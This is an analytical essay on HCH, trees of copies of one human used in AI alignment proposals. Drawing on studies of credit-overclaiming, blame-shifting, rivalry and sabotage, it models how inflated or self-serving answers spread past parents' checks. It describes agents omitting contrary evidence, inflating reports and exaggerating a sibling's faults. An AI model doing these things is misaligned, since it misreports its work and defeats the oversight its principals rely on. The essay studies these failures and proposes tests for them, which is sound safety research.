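Ross and Sicoly (1979), in *Egocentric biases in availability and attribution*, begin with the familiar problem of deciding which research collaborator contributed more and should be first author. They also asked each spouse in married couples to estimate their own share of household activities such as shopping for groceries, caring for the children and making financial decisions. Schroeder (2017), in *Who's Really Doing the Work?*, reports that the two spouses' estimates added up to 103% on average. Spouses were just as likely to overestimate their part in starting arguments or messing up the house. People have little reason to boast about these things, which suggests that they overestimate because they remember their own actions better than their spouse's.

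A simple model shows what such figures imply. Suppose n people do equal amounts of work, and each takes account of all his own work but only a fraction m of everybody else's. Each then claims a share of

1 / (1 + (n − 1)m),

and together they claim n times as much. For two people to claim 103%, m has to be about 0.94. If m stays the same, three people will claim 104% and six will claim 105%. The total rises with the size of the group, but not by much.

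Schroeder, Caruso and Epley (2016), in *Many hands make overlooked work*, predicted that members of larger groups would overclaim more, because each has more of other people's work to overlook. They tested this in two field studies and two experiments. In one experiment, they randomly assigned 339 visitors to the Chicago Museum of Science and Industry to teams of three or six for a handgrip competition. Each visitor squeezed a handgrip as many times as possible in a minute, while a counter recorded the squeezes, and then estimated their own percentage of the team's total. In half the teams, members had to estimate every teammate's share before their own.

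Members' claimed shares added up to an average of 104% in teams of three and nearly 114% in teams of six. The highest average, 122.8%, came from teams of six whose members estimated only their own shares. Schroeder argues that self-esteem is an unlikely explanation, since squeezing a handgrip isn't central to anyone's sense of worth. This seems right for most visitors, although it was a competition and some may have wanted to do well.

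In the simple model, the figure for teams of three again gives an m of 0.94, but the figure for teams of six gives 0.85. So members of larger teams had more teammates whose work they could overlook, and they also seem to have overlooked more of each teammate's work.

The other three studies found larger totals. One surveyed students in MBA study groups, and Schroeder reports that groups of eight or more claimed over 140% on average. In another, 1,962 people online recalled a group they had belonged to. Their claims implied a total of 171% for large groups and 141% for small ones. People may tend to recall a group in which they did a lot, so the handgrip experiment is better evidence of the size of the bias, at least for simple tasks.

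The remaining study reanalysed data on journal articles from *The Costs and Benefits of Undoing Egocentric Responsibility Assessments in Groups* (Caruso, Epley and Bazerman, 2006). In the original data, the shares of the work that co-authors claimed added up to 140% per article on average. The reanalysis used first authors' claims to compare articles with different numbers of authors, and the implied total rose from 205% for three authors to nearly 261% for six. First authors often do more than an equal share, which may partly explain why these totals are so high. All four studies found the same effect of group size, but they are not independent replications. The same three researchers conducted all of them, and this one reused data that two of the three had helped to collect.

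None of these groups was much like HCH, where siblings never meet. A copy that has never heard of its siblings can't estimate its share of the joint work, and nobody asks it to. Its parent can more easily overclaim. In the flood case the parent and its three children each work for an hour, so the parent's share of the total time is a quarter. The parent remembers its own hour in detail but sees each child's hour only as a page of text. If the page covers a quarter of the work behind it, m is 0.25 and the parent will put its own share at 57%. It will overlook even more work if the children relied on dozens of copies further down. Schroeder describes one experiment in which members' claimed shares added up to about 110% in teams of three and about 120% in teams of two with a manager.

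The parent's overestimate of its own part can do harm even if it never tells anyone "57%". It may overrule the flood estimate on a hunch, or use up the remaining budget refining its own reasoning. Credit assignment has then gone wrong even though nobody wanted credit. If the barrier turns out to be a mistake, the same parent can be expected to take too much of the blame, searching its own hour of work for an error that a child made in reading the gauge. Wentworth predicts the opposite about blame, but that would require self-image, habit or some expected gain in addition to the overestimate.

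Copies can correct this bias more easily than ordinary colleagues can. The parent has just spent an hour as Hugh and knows roughly how much Hugh can do in that time, so it can estimate how much work a short answer may have taken the child, if it thinks to do so. Schroeder mentions experiments by Savitsky and colleagues in which people overclaimed much less when they thought of their collaborators as separate individuals rather than as "the rest of the group". Copies of one man may be especially easy to lump together.

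A parent could counter this by listing its children's questions before it weighs their answers. According to Chicago Booth's *Why teams overinflate their contributions*, people overclaimed less even when they had only listed the other members' names first. But in the reanalysis of journal articles, considering the other authors first only lowered the total for six authors from nearly 261% to 220%, still far above 100%.

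Caruso and colleagues also found that members who had contributed a lot were less satisfied and less interested in working with the group again after considering what others had done. A parent in basic HCH can ignore the problem of reduced interest in working together, because the copies will not work together again.

Hugh may not think he needs the remedy. Schroeder told Medical Xpress (2016) that people believed their reports were accurate and were surprised by how much they overclaimed. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross found that people rated themselves as less susceptible to various biases than the average American, classmates in a seminar or fellow travellers at an airport. So asking Hugh whether he overclaims credit is a poor way to find out whether his copies will.

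The parent might apply the same double standard inside the tree. It could suspect that the flood copy made its search sound better than it was, because people do that sort of thing, while feeling sure that its own report is fair. It could think itself more honest than an ordinary subordinate, but the flood copy was the same person an hour or two ago, so the parent would need some other reason to distrust it, such as the pressure of a late correction. It is hard to predict whether people would see a copy's biases as easily as they see a stranger's or overlook them as they overlook their own.

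### Letting someone else choose

A parent in HCH can delegate a decision as well as a factual question. Suppose the barrier can't protect the whole city, and somebody has to decide whether to leave out the harbour or a district of small farms. The parent has enough time left to decide this itself, but it asks a child to choose and passes on the answer.

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested whether people delegate an unpleasant choice to escape blame. They put students in Zurich into anonymous groups of one A, one B and two Cs. A could give everyone 5 points, or give himself and B 9 points each and the Cs 1 each. In some versions, A could instead hand the choice to B, who then had to make it. In some versions, one of the Cs, picked at random, could pay 1 point to take away up to 7 points from the other players. Each point was worth three Swiss francs.

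Delegation was a very effective way for A to avoid punishment. When A chose the unequal split himself, he lost 4.27 points on average. When he delegated and B chose the unequal split, A lost only 1.31 points and B lost 3.96. Allowing for the chance that B would choose the equal split, A's expected payoff was 5.93 points if he delegated, 4.80 if he chose the equal split himself and 4.73 if he chose the unequal one.

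When the Cs could punish, 20 of 36 As delegated (56%), compared with 6 of 35 (17%) when they could not. These numbers are small because only the As could delegate, although 284 students took part. Bartling and Fischbacher later had another 96 students play the version with punishment ten times each, in changing groups. The Cs again punished mainly whoever had made the choice, and the share of As who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five. Bartling and Fischbacher also cite an experiment by Coffman (2011) with a different game, in which people were punished less for taking money from a recipient through an intermediary than for keeping it from him directly.

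Much of this would not carry over to basic HCH. A child cannot be punished once it has returned its answer, and neither can its parent once it replies. If the city is angry about the farms, it will be angry with Hugh, whichever copy made the choice. So most of the increase from 17% to 56% should disappear, unless the copies expect somebody to call them back.

The six As who delegated without the threat of punishment are more relevant to Wentworth's claim. They could have chosen the unequal split themselves and been certain of 9 points, but by delegating they risked getting 5. Five of the six Bs chose the unequal split, so delegating was worth about 8.3 points on average. Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that choosing the unequal split oneself may be psychologically unpleasant. An A who delegates can receive the higher payment without showing himself that he is greedy. This explanation is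 plausible, but the experiment did not test it, and six people are too few to give a reliable rate.

If self-image was the reason, delegating to a copy should be less comforting. An A whose B was greedy could still think that he himself would have been fair, but a parent whose child leaves out the farms has just learned what someone with its own character does when facing that choice. The parent may prefer not to think about this, and telling itself that "another copy decided" may be enough to avoid it.

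Other people can judge responsibility differently. Bartling and Fischbacher propose that a player is responsible for an unequal split to the extent that his move made it more likely. Their measure explained 42% of the variation in punishment, compared with 21% for a measure based only on the outcome and 29% for one based on intentions. Suppose A and B are equally likely to be unfair. Handing the choice to B doesn't change the probability of an unequal split, but B's choosing one makes it certain, so B is responsible for all of it. People's beliefs in Zurich were close to this, and B's share of the responsibility came to 98%.

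In HCH the parent and child are equally likely to be unfair because they are the same man. This measure would blame only the child, although the parent would probably have chosen the same way. Suppose we extend the measure to honest mistakes, and Hugh misreads old gauges one time in five. All the blame then falls on whichever copy had the gauge records. This correctly identifies who made the mistake, but it does not help the parent do better next time, because another Hugh would misread the gauge just as often. Changing the question or looking for a different kind of record would help more.

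People may also look for a culprit when they have nothing to gain from finding one. Of the 71 Cs whose decisions on the case were recorded, 52 were willing to give up a point to punish somebody if A chose the unequal split, although they played only once and could not recover the point. A parent that has received a bad flood estimate might similarly spend ten minutes working out which child to blame. That time would be well spent if it helped the parent ask a better question, but not if the parent only wanted the right copy to be blamed.

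The flood copy has no B to blame, but it can blame the gauge. In another version of the game, A could leave the choice to a die that had a 40% chance of producing the unequal split. When it did, A lost 2.98 points on average, compared with 4.64 when he chose the unequal split himself. So people accept chance as a partial excuse, even when someone chose to rely on it. A faulty official record may be a better excuse, since the flood copy did not choose it.

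### A habit without the wish behind it

Trained agents need not have any tendency to take credit or shift blame if, as Rohin Shah hopes, they lack most human wants. He imagines an AI system, rather than an emulated person who behaves as people do in ordinary life. The system would be roughly as good as a human at the task, and trained either to imitate people doing it or to maximise a reward based on human preferences. He acknowledges that this leaves open how to build a system that only tries to do its task, which he considers the hard part, but he thinks that question is separate from whether a bureaucracy of such agents would work.

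Wentworth answers that the agents in these proposals generally do mimic humans. He thinks HCH was meant to solve problems too hard for one person while keeping the safety benefits of training on human behaviour. If so, its defenders can't both rely on the agents' resemblance to Hugh when they argue that the tree is safe and ignore it when they discuss office politics.

An imitation can reproduce Hugh's habit without any motive of its own. Suppose Hugh writes answers as training examples. For 300 of them he finds evidence against his conclusion, and in 60 of those he leaves it out. A model that learns to predict his answers from the questions and the documents he read will leave out such evidence about one time in five.

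Some habits are easier for a model to pick up than others. If Hugh's answers often contain the phrase "after a systematic audit", the model can learn to write it whether or not there was an audit. An omission is less visible, because if the examples include only questions and answers, they don't show what Hugh left out. But the model is still trained on a thousand tidy answers, and it may go on writing them when it finds the upstream gauge for itself.

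Unequal memory could arise without any imitation of Hugh. A model acting as a parent may see all its own working but only the final text from each child. If it gives more weight to what it sees in detail, it will overrate its own part. Developers could test this by labelling the same work sometimes as the model's own and sometimes as a child's, then asking the model which parts of the answer to rely on. They could include both mistakes and successes to see whether the model favours itself or just pays most attention to its own work.

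The difference between a habit and a wish matters when someone tries to correct the behaviour. Suppose the parent ends every question with a request for the best evidence against the answer. A copy that omitted the upstream gauge out of habit will probably now mention it, since it has no reason not to. A copy that wants to be the one who saved the city may list a few weak objections and still omit the gauge. But if Hugh had that wish and behaved this way in the training examples, a good imitation will do the same. The more closely a model imitates Hugh across situations, the less it matters in practice whether the model has the wish.

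Shah's reply is more convincing if developers do more than imitate. They could pay a second person to read what Hugh read and discard any example in which he left out something important. If this reader catches 45 of the 60 omissions, 255 examples with contrary evidence remain, and Hugh leaves it out in 15 of them, so the rate falls from 20% to about 6%. If 1,000 copies in a tree came across evidence against their answers, about 60 would still leave it out, and these omissions would tend to be the kind the reader found hardest to notice.

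## Whether people rank themselves against their own copies

A person can overclaim credit without thinking about anyone else, but seeking status means wanting to rank above other people. Siblings in HCH resemble each other more than any two living people do, and psychologists have given reasons for two opposite predictions about how such similarity affects competition. Copies of Hugh should be fierce rivals if people compete hardest with those most like them, but should hardly compete at all if people are most loyal to those most like them. Nobody can run the experiment on copies, so the evidence comes from friends, twins and strangers whose scores are shown side by side.

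### Rivalry between people who are alike

The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in *A Theory of Social Comparison Processes* (1954) that people have a drive to evaluate their opinions and abilities. They prefer an objective standard, such as a stopwatch. *Social Comparison Activity Under Threat* (1989) explains that when they have none, they compare themselves with other people. Festinger thought they would learn the most from comparing themselves with someone similar. A weekend chess player learns much more about his ability by playing someone of about his own strength than by losing to a grandmaster. Festinger also thought that people feel constant pressure to improve their abilities. If everyone wants to be slightly better than the people most like him, similar people will compete.

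The flood copy has no objective standard for its estimate, because it will never learn how often the river floods. Its siblings are also ideal people to compare itself with, since they have the same training and the same hour to work in. But the comparison can't show which of them is more able. In Holmstrom's model, output is the sum of ability, effort and luck, so the difference between two workers' outputs is

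y₁ − y₂ = (η₁ − η₂) + (a₁ − a₂) + (ε₁ − ε₂).

Being outdone by a colleague usually hurts because of the difference in ability, but copies have the same ability. If the cost copy writes the better report, it worked harder, had an easier question or was lucky, and the flood copy learns that it could have written such a report too. That may be a comfort, but it may also sting more than losing to a colleague, because the flood copy can't tell itself that the other copy is more talented.

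Abraham Tesser's self-evaluation maintenance model deals with feelings like these. Tesser assumes that people want to think well of themselves, and that another person's success can raise or lower their opinion of themselves. The effect depends on how close they are to that person and whether the success is in something that matters to how they see themselves. A novelist may be proud of a brother who becomes a famous surgeon, but much less pleased if the brother becomes a famous novelist. A stranger's success has little effect in either direction.

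A crude version of the model is

change in self-evaluation = C × D × (1 − 2R),

where C is closeness, D is how much better the other person did, and R is how much the subject matters to one's self-image. C and R run from 0 to 1. Suppose D is 10 and R is 0.9. A stranger's success, with C at 0.1, then lowers self-evaluation by 0.8, and a friend's, with C at 0.6, lowers it by 4.8. If a copy counts as perfectly close, its success lowers self-evaluation by 8. With R at 0.1 the sign changes, and the copy's success raises self-evaluation by 8.

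People can protect their self-image from someone who outperforms them by seeing less of that person, losing interest in the subject, or narrowing the gap in performance. Brothers often take up different pursuits, so that one is the musician and the other the athlete. Copies of Hugh start with the same self-image, and an hour gives them little time to stop caring about being good at estimates.

People can narrow the gap by making the other person do worse. Tesser and Jonathan Smith tested this in *Some Effects of Task Relevance and Friendship on Helping* (1980), using pairs of friends who played a word-guessing game alongside strangers. The experimenters told players that they had done poorly, then had them choose clues for a friend and for a stranger from a set in which some were much harder than others. Players helped their friends more than the strangers when the experimenters had described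 the task as only a game, but tended to help the strangers more when they had described it as a measure of important abilities.

Pemberton and Sedikides (2001), in *When Do Individuals Help Close Others Improve*, used the model to make a similar prediction about advice. They expected a person to give close others less of the information that would help them improve, for fear of being outperformed later.

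Like Tesser and Smith's players, a parent in HCH chooses clues, because it decides how much context to send with each question. A parent that felt threatened could ask about floods without mentioning that old gauge readings are often unreliable. But that would spoil an estimate it needs for its own answer, whereas Tesser and Smith's players lost nothing when a friend guessed wrong. The fear that Pemberton and Sedikides describe also concerns later contests, and a copy that answers only one question has none. A vain parent would do better to get the best estimate it can and present the clever part as its own work.

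A larger problem with applying Tesser's model to copies is that his evidence is about friends and relatives. Putting C at 1 assumes that a trend among them continues as far as a copy with the same childhood memories, but the trend may reverse before that point. If the flood copy thinks of the cost copy's good report as something Hugh did, it may take pride in the report without comparing itself to the cost copy.

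### Loyalty between people who are alike

Identical twins are the closest thing to copies of a person that psychologists can study. In *Cooperation and competition between twins*, Segal and Hershberger (1999) had 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs, aged 10 to 82, play a Prisoner's Dilemma. They expected closer relatives to cooperate more, for the evolutionary reason that someone who helps a relative helps copies of his own genes. As they expected, identical twins, who are more closely related than fraternal twins, cooperated more often and more consistently.

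This is evidence that more similar people are more generous to each other, but a Prisoner's Dilemma only measures whether people will take a gain at a partner's expense, and doesn't rank them by ability. The result is compatible with Tesser's model, because a man might split every prize with his twin and still hate losing to him at chess. A twin might also cooperate because he believes his twin will choose as he does. The same reasoning could lead a thousand copies of Hugh to check their figures.

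Loh and Elliott (1998), in *Cooperation and competition as a function of zygosity*, got a more mixed result from 31 identical and 24 fraternal pairs of Singaporean twins aged seven to nine. The children pulled an apparatus to win marbles. When they could share the winnings only by taking turns, the fraternal twins competed more, as Loh and Elliott had predicted. When every success rewarded both twins, the identical twins were markedly more competitive, although neither could win marbles at the other's expense. They competed over which end of the apparatus each would use.

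Loh and Elliott could not trace this to how parents said they treated the twins or to how much time the twins spent together. They suggest that identical twins have no settled order of dominance. This explanation is only weakly supported, since they offered it after an unexpected result in a small group of young children. But the children did compete, even though they had something close to the single payoff of Marschak and Radner's teams.

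In basic HCH the parent assigns the questions, so siblings have no roles to quarrel over. In strong HCH they could. For example, three copies that can write to each other might have to decide who will draft their joint report, when none of them has more experience or a better record than the others.

Both studies are hard to apply to copies because twins have known each other since birth and have to face each other after the experiment. The flood copy and the cost copy share Hugh's memories, but neither remembers the other. Some of the loyalty between twins may come from affection or from the prospect of meeting again, and a copy that answers a single question would have neither reason to be loyal.

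Twins also have separate reputations. They have their own names and school reports, and relatives have compared them since early childhood. The city knows only Hugh, so the flood copy won't gain a reputation of its own outside the tree. Some of the rivalry between twins may come from this history, which copies would lack too. So twins may be both more loyal and more competitive than copies would be, and these studies don't show which difference is larger.

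In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects copies in a clan to trust each other even more than identical twins do, enough for the clan to raise money, accept liability and negotiate wages as a unit. He also expects clans to pay for young members to do impressive things that many older copies could then brag about. This is the pride that Tesser's model predicts people feel when someone close to them succeeds, except that the success would often be in something the older copies also care about.

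Yet Hanson also expects clans to avoid having members argue or compete, to preserve their unity. He adds that relations would be simpler with only one member of each clan in any social setting. Clans would need these precautions only if copies could fall out, so on this view their loyalty depends partly on keeping them apart. HCH puts every copy on the same project, although copies that each answer only one question never meet.

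Hanson tried out some of these intuitions in *Help Me Imagine*, where he asked readers to picture a close community of up to a few hundred people, copied a hundred times and spread around the world. He thought a member might want to hear nothing about the other copies, or might want to know everything, including how many copies of his own marriage had lasted. If a few copies of a man ran away, the wives of the other copies might start to worry. In this example, people treat a copy's conduct as evidence about themselves or their partners. Likewise, a flood copy that heard two other copies had misread old gauges might feel more alarmed than superior, and recheck its own readings.

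Loyalty among copies can lead to nepotism, which Hanson thinks would be worse within clans than it is within families today. He thinks the em world would need strong policies to suppress it, and he is particularly worried about expert advice, which people would trust less if experts favoured their own clan. A copy in a tree made up only of Hughs has no outsiders to slight, but the problem appears when the city brings in an engineer to check Hugh's work. Suppose the engineer disputes the flood estimate and the parent asks a fresh copy of Hugh to judge between them. The copy had no part in the estimate, but it may still side with Hugh out of loyalty. Even without any feeling of loyalty, it may be biased towards his reasoning because it would have reasoned the same way.

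### Paying for a rank that earns nothing

In *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2013) tested whether people compete for rank even without the money or promotion it usually brings. They recruited 585 students in Rennes and Lyon for sessions of ten periods. In each period, participants received a flat wage of one euro, joined a new group of three, and had two minutes to decode numbers into letters. The task was deliberately dull, and participants could stop and read a magazine without losing pay.

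Participants who saw only their own score solved an average of 23.15 items per period. Those who also saw the other two participants' scores solved 28.84, about 25% more. The share of cases in which someone did no work fell from 7.8% to 0.6%. Learning their rank therefore had a sizeable effect on participants' effort, even though rank earned them nothing. A copy that never learns its rank would lack this reason to work.

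In other versions, participants could change the ranking after seeing the scores. Some could pay to add items to their own score. Others could pay to remove items from someone else's, which lowered the victim's rank but not their earnings. In a typical period, about 15% of participants inflated their own scores and about 7% sabotaged a groupmate. Over a whole session, roughly 35% of the participants given each option used it at least once. Those who sabotaged spent an average of 20% of that period's wage on it.

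In another version, Charness and colleagues gave the top scorer a gold medal on the screen and the bottom scorer a donkey hat. The share of participants who sabotaged in a typical period rose to about 14%, and just over half did so at least once in a session. The possibility of sabotage also made people work less. In the version without medals, the average score before any sabotage was only 25.51. Those who never sabotaged anyone put in less effort, even in periods when nobody had sabotaged them.

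Saboteurs tended to target the person ranked immediately above them, and people sabotaged more and inflated their scores more when they had tied with someone. Copies of Hugh working on the same problem would tie, or nearly tie, more often than strangers do.

A small calculation shows why this matters. Let two people's scores vary independently, with variance τ² due to ability and σ² due to luck. If one of them secretly adds b points, his chance of coming out ahead is

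Φ(b / √(2(τ² + σ²))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Take b = 5 and σ = 5. Between strangers whose abilities vary with τ = 10, the extra points raise the chance from 50% to about 62%. Between copies τ is zero, and the chance rises to 76%. So a small exaggeration is worth more against a copy than against a stranger, as long as somebody is ranking them. If all the copies exaggerate equally, nobody's rank changes and the parent gets inflated reports from everyone.

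When all three members of a group came from the same school, they sabotaged each other less but inflated their own scores more. This fits both predictions fairly well, since people seem reluctant to hurt those who resemble them and also especially keen to come out ahead of them. The finding is suggestive at best, because it comes from a regression on groups that happened to match, and a shared school is a much weaker bond than a shared past.

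Each new group could see how often a member had finished first and last in earlier periods, so the participants may have been building a reputation during the session. *Positional enhancement in effort-based social comparisons* (Nieboer, 2022) used the same decoding task with 477 people in London, again in changing groups of three, but showed no past ranks or medals and never mentioned ranking. Participants saw three bars with the scores above them. They could spend up to their whole wage of £1 per period on extra points but couldn't sabotage anyone, so the study replicates only half of the earlier experiment.

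Of the 384 people who could buy points, 220 (57%) did so at least once. Those who saw the others' real scores before deciding spent about 4% of their wages on average, while those who didn't spent about 9%. Nieboer had thought people might buy more when nobody could tell they had done so, but neither revealing the purchases afterwards nor showing participants' first names made a clear difference. He concludes that people were insuring themselves against being outranked by scores they couldn't see.

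Participants also became less likely to buy points with experience. About 32% bought them in the first two periods, compared with 15–20% in most later ones. Some may have learned that it was a waste of money, or found that the others were buying points too. A single-question copy is always in its first period. It has whatever Hugh learned about such contests before he was copied, but it can't learn from its own attempts that this one isn't worth winning.

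### What a contest for rank would need

The participants in these experiments had several things that a copy may lack. A contest for status among copies would need:

1. a rank that the copies can see, or at least imagine;
2. an audience whose opinion they care about, which might be only themselves;
3. a comparison that matters to them;
4. some way to change the result.

Siblings in basic HCH do not normally see each other's answers, and a copy may not know that it has siblings. The flood copy can still imagine that the others are doing better, particularly if the parent's note mentions them. Nieboer's results suggest that uncertainty about the others can make people exaggerate more, but his participants knew that the scores would soon appear on a screen. The flood copy will never see any comparison, and neither experiment tested whether people will give something up to win a ranking whose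 result they will never learn.

The parent compares its children because it has to decide how far to rely on each answer. If it has sent the same question to three copies with different records, it may prefer one copy's answer to the others. This gives the children a reason to try to impress the parent, but the parent is also a copy of Hugh and knows all his tricks. If Hugh has been writing "after a systematic audit" for twenty years, the parent knows how much checking the phrase implies. A child that remembers this has less reason to use it. The parent can undo this effect by asking for "the most rigorous answer", which turns an ordinary request into a competition to sound rigorous.

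Copies might still care how they compare with each other, even though they all know that they are equally able. In the decoding task, people gave up part of their wages to look better at matching letters to numbers for two minutes, though hardly anyone's self-respect can depend on that skill. Copies can also differ in things other than ability, such as whose answer the parent used or who received the more important question.

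A copy near the root may therefore feel superior to one far below it, since it works on the city's question while another Hugh looks up the price of steel. People sometimes feel superior because of a position they did nothing to earn. Charness and colleagues cite experiments in which status affected negotiations and coordination games, and note that in most such studies the experimenters assigned the status. Hanson expects a similar division among ems, where speed marks status, so a fast copy might look down on a slow copy of the same person.

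A higher copy can feel this kind of superiority even when the copies aren't competing. The copy pricing steel may not know where it is in the tree, so it has no reason to resent anything. The harm comes when the higher copy dismisses a good answer because it came from a lower one. In the simplified flood case, a parent that ignores the flood copy's report harms the city as much as a flood copy that is too afraid of blame to report what it found. A parent can remind itself that the copy below is the same man with a duller question, and it has better grounds for believing this than any manager has for believing it of a subordinate.

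Basic HCH limits competition most by restricting the remaining condition, the means to change the result. The flood copy can't sabotage the cost copy's work because it can't reach it, but it can make its own work look better because it writes the text that the parent reads. Charness and colleagues studied both methods and found that people whose groupmates came from the same school used sabotage less and did more to make their own results look better, so HCH leaves open the method that they used more.

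Sabotage becomes possible again when a parent gives a new copy an earlier answer and asks what is wrong with it. The checker can exaggerate minor faults to lower the parent's opinion of its rival's work, and the other copy has finished and can't reply. This is a problem because such checks are one of the main ways to catch a copy's mistakes. The parent could occasionally send the checker an answer that the parent already knows is sound, and see whether the checker invents a fault. The parent could also avoid mentioning that another copy wrote the answer, though Hugh may recognise his own style.

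Strong HCH can meet all four conditions. Copies that share a memory can read one another's answers, and if the memory records who wrote what, they can count whose work the parents used. That count would resemble the record of first and last places that Charness and colleagues showed to each new group. Copies that can edit the memory could also delete or rewrite a sibling's notes. Omitting authors' names would make ranking harder, but parents need to know which copy has spent days learning to read river gauges. Parents could keep that information where only a parent deciding whom to ask can see it, and protect finished notes from later changes.

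## How self-serving answers can spread without anyone intending it

A parent in HCH reads several answers and writes one, and whatever it leaves out goes no further. Wentworth thinks this filtering can cause much of the damage that people usually blame on office politics. If parents pass on the answers that persuade them, confident answers and good excuses will travel further up the tree than hesitant answers and admissions of error, even if every copy is trying to help.

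The argument requires only that answers differ and that the most persuasive answer is sometimes not the most accurate. It holds regardless of why a copy inflated its answer. The shared-interest argument doesn't rebut it, because copies that all want the same thing still have to decide which answers to believe.

### Selection among answers

Wentworth takes the idea from *Unconscious Economics*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about how incentives work. Suppose a website pays people for each view of their videos. Some will deliberately write misleading titles. Others will make the videos they like, see which ones do well, and make more of those. But even if nobody changes at all, the people whose natural style is a bit sensational will get more views, and over time they will gain influence and crowd out the rest. *Unconscious Economics* argues that this last effect, selection, is probably more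 important than deliberate scheming, although economics courses cover it much less.

The essay's other main example is a firm that pays its salespeople by commission and doesn't penalise them for bad reviews. The more Machiavellian salespeople sell more and get promoted. They then set the firm's policies, and may choose those they sincerely think are best.

It is not obvious how this applies to basic HCH, where a copy has no career and never learns how its answer was received. Dai said he couldn't see how the essay applied to HCH and asked for an example.

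Wentworth replied that in basic HCH the selection acts mostly on messages. He imagines a copy far down the tree that ignores its question and instead writes that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, and gives an argument. If people tend to pass on arguments of that kind, it moves up the tree whether or not it is correct. An enormous tree will produce many such messages. When two of them reach the same copy, that copy has to choose between them, so a message that reaches the top may have been chosen over a great many others.

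In the flood case, the copy pricing steel might suspect that the barrier would push floodwater towards a hospital, and write that the city must hear about this at once. Its parent can't check the hydraulics in the time it has left and doesn't want to suppress a warning about a hospital, so it passes the warning on. The next copy up is in the same position but knows even less about where the warning came from. The tree has worked well if the warning is true, but each copy would have had the same reason to pass on a false one.

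Selection can also favour a copy that knows less. Suppose the parent asks two copies for a flood estimate and gives them different records. One reads only the corrected gauge records and answers "once in 25 years". The other also reads the upstream gauge records and answers "once in 25 to 50 years, depending on the tributary". The parent needs a single figure, so it uses the first. The first copy hid nothing, since it had never seen the upstream records, but the city gets a figure that looks more certain than it is.

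Wentworth thinks the same process would favour the distortions that he expects copies to introduce by reflex. An answer is more convincing if its author has left out the evidence against it, and if a copy successfully shifts the blame for a mistake, its version of events will presumably spread further. Suppose the river later rises less than the estimate implied, and the parent calls two copies back to ask why. One blames the gauge. The other explains at length that it misunderstood the question, that the question was badly worded, and that it should have asked for more records. The parent's report has room for only one line, so the parent writes that the gauge was faulty.

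When parents can call the same copy repeatedly, as in strong HCH, Wentworth expects selection to also work in the more usual way, on the copies themselves. A parent may keep returning to the child whose answers are easiest to use. The copies started with the same character, so selection can only favour differences they developed later, such as a habit of leaving out ranges. But if the favoured copy also writes the guidance in the shared memory, newer copies may learn the habit from that guidance, much as Machiavellian salespeople end up setting policy.

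A review posted under *Unconscious Economics* points out that people can't avoid the effects of incentives just by deciding not to respond to them. They also have to work out what the incentives are and which outcomes those incentives favour. Hugh could sincerely resolve to be honest before entering HCH, and his copies could all keep that resolution without noticing that they preferred answers with a single figure.

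### From one answer in a hundred to nearly all

A simple model gives some idea of how fast this could happen. Call an answer inflated if it looks better supported than it is, for whatever reason. Let pₙ be the share of inflated answers n levels above the bottom of the tree. Suppose that every parent consults ten copies and that its own answer is inflated if it receives even one inflated answer. Its answer is then sound only if all ten answers it receives are sound, so

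pₙ₊₁ = 1 − (1 − pₙ)¹⁰.

If 1% of the answers at the bottom are inflated, the share of inflated answers rises to 9.6% one level up, 63.4% at the second level and over 99.99% at the third. A copy at the third level depends on 1,000 answers from the bottom, and the chance that all of them are sound is about 1 in 23,000.

Making inflated answers rarer helps little in a large tree. Christiano's ten-level tree has a billion copies at the bottom. If one in a million of them inflated its answer, the tree would contain about a thousand inflated answers, and the top copy would almost certainly rely on at least one.

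Parents can also catch inflated answers and discard them. If a parent catches each one with probability d, the equation becomes

pₙ₊₁ = 1 − (1 − (1 − d) × pₙ)¹⁰.

While pₙ is small, the right-hand side is close to 10 × (1 − d) × pₙ. The share therefore shrinks from level to level if 10 × (1 − d) is below 1, which requires d to be above 90%. A parent that consults ten copies has ten chances to let an inflated answer through, so it must miss fewer than one in ten inflated answers for the share to shrink.

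If 1% of the bottom answers in Christiano's tree are inflated and parents catch 95% of the inflated answers they see, the chance that the top answer is inflated is about 1 in 50,000. If parents catch only 80%, which is on the other side of this threshold, the chance is about 78%.

A narrower tree is easier to protect. If each copy consults only two others, parents need to catch just over half of the inflated answers. Such a tree needs 30 steps instead of nine to have a billion copies at the bottom. But if parents catch 60%, the share of inflated answers shrinks by about a fifth at each step up, so the extra steps do no harm.

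Some of the model's assumptions are too pessimistic. An exaggerated steel price may not change whether the city should build. If an inflated answer that the parent misses spoils the parent's own answer only one time in five, the condition becomes 10 × 0.2 × (1 − d) < 1, and catching just over half of the inflated answers is enough even with ten children.

Other assumptions are too optimistic. The model assumes all inflation starts at the bottom, but parents can inflate their answers as well. If each parent does so 1% of the time and catches 95% of the inflated answers it receives, the share of inflated answers settles at about 2% instead of shrinking towards zero. The model also ignores false alarms. Suppose a parent just above the bottom catches 95% of inflated answers but wrongly rejects one sound answer in ten. Because sound answers are much more common at that level, about nine out of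 ten of its rejections will be mistakes, and it will use up its hour asking the same questions again.

The model also assumes that each parent's check is independent of the checks below it, which is especially doubtful when copies of the same man do all the checking.

### What one Hugh misses

A parent in HCH is also a copy of Hugh, so it already knows the excuses he makes, whereas a manager takes years to learn a subordinate's. If a copy were deliberately exaggerating, its parent would be hard to fool.

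A copy that has fooled itself is harder to catch, because its parent is also Hugh and may find the same reasoning convincing. The flood copy thought the tributary was a good enough reason to leave out the upstream gauge, and its parent may agree.

The parent hasn't just finished a neat paragraph that the upstream gauge would spoil, so it may see that the tributary is a weak excuse for leaving the gauge out. But it can judge the excuse only if the flood copy mentions it, and an answer that leaves out the gauge will probably leave out the tributary too.

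Suppose parents catch 95% of the inflated answers from the bottom, but the 5% they miss are all of a kind that no Hugh ever notices. At the first level, the result is the same as if each parent had missed a random 5%. After that, the only inflated answers left are the kind Hugh never notices, so they spread as they would without any checking.

| Levels above the bottom | Nobody checks | Parents miss a random 5% | Parents all miss the same 5% |
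|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 9.6% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 2 | 63.4% | 0.25% | 4.9% |
| 3 | over 99.99% | 0.12% | 39% |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 0.06% | 99% |

So a test of how well parents catch inflated answers from their own children could be badly misleading. It would measure d at 95%, well above the threshold, in a tree that fails three levels further up. A better test would plant an inflated answer at the bottom and follow it through several levels.

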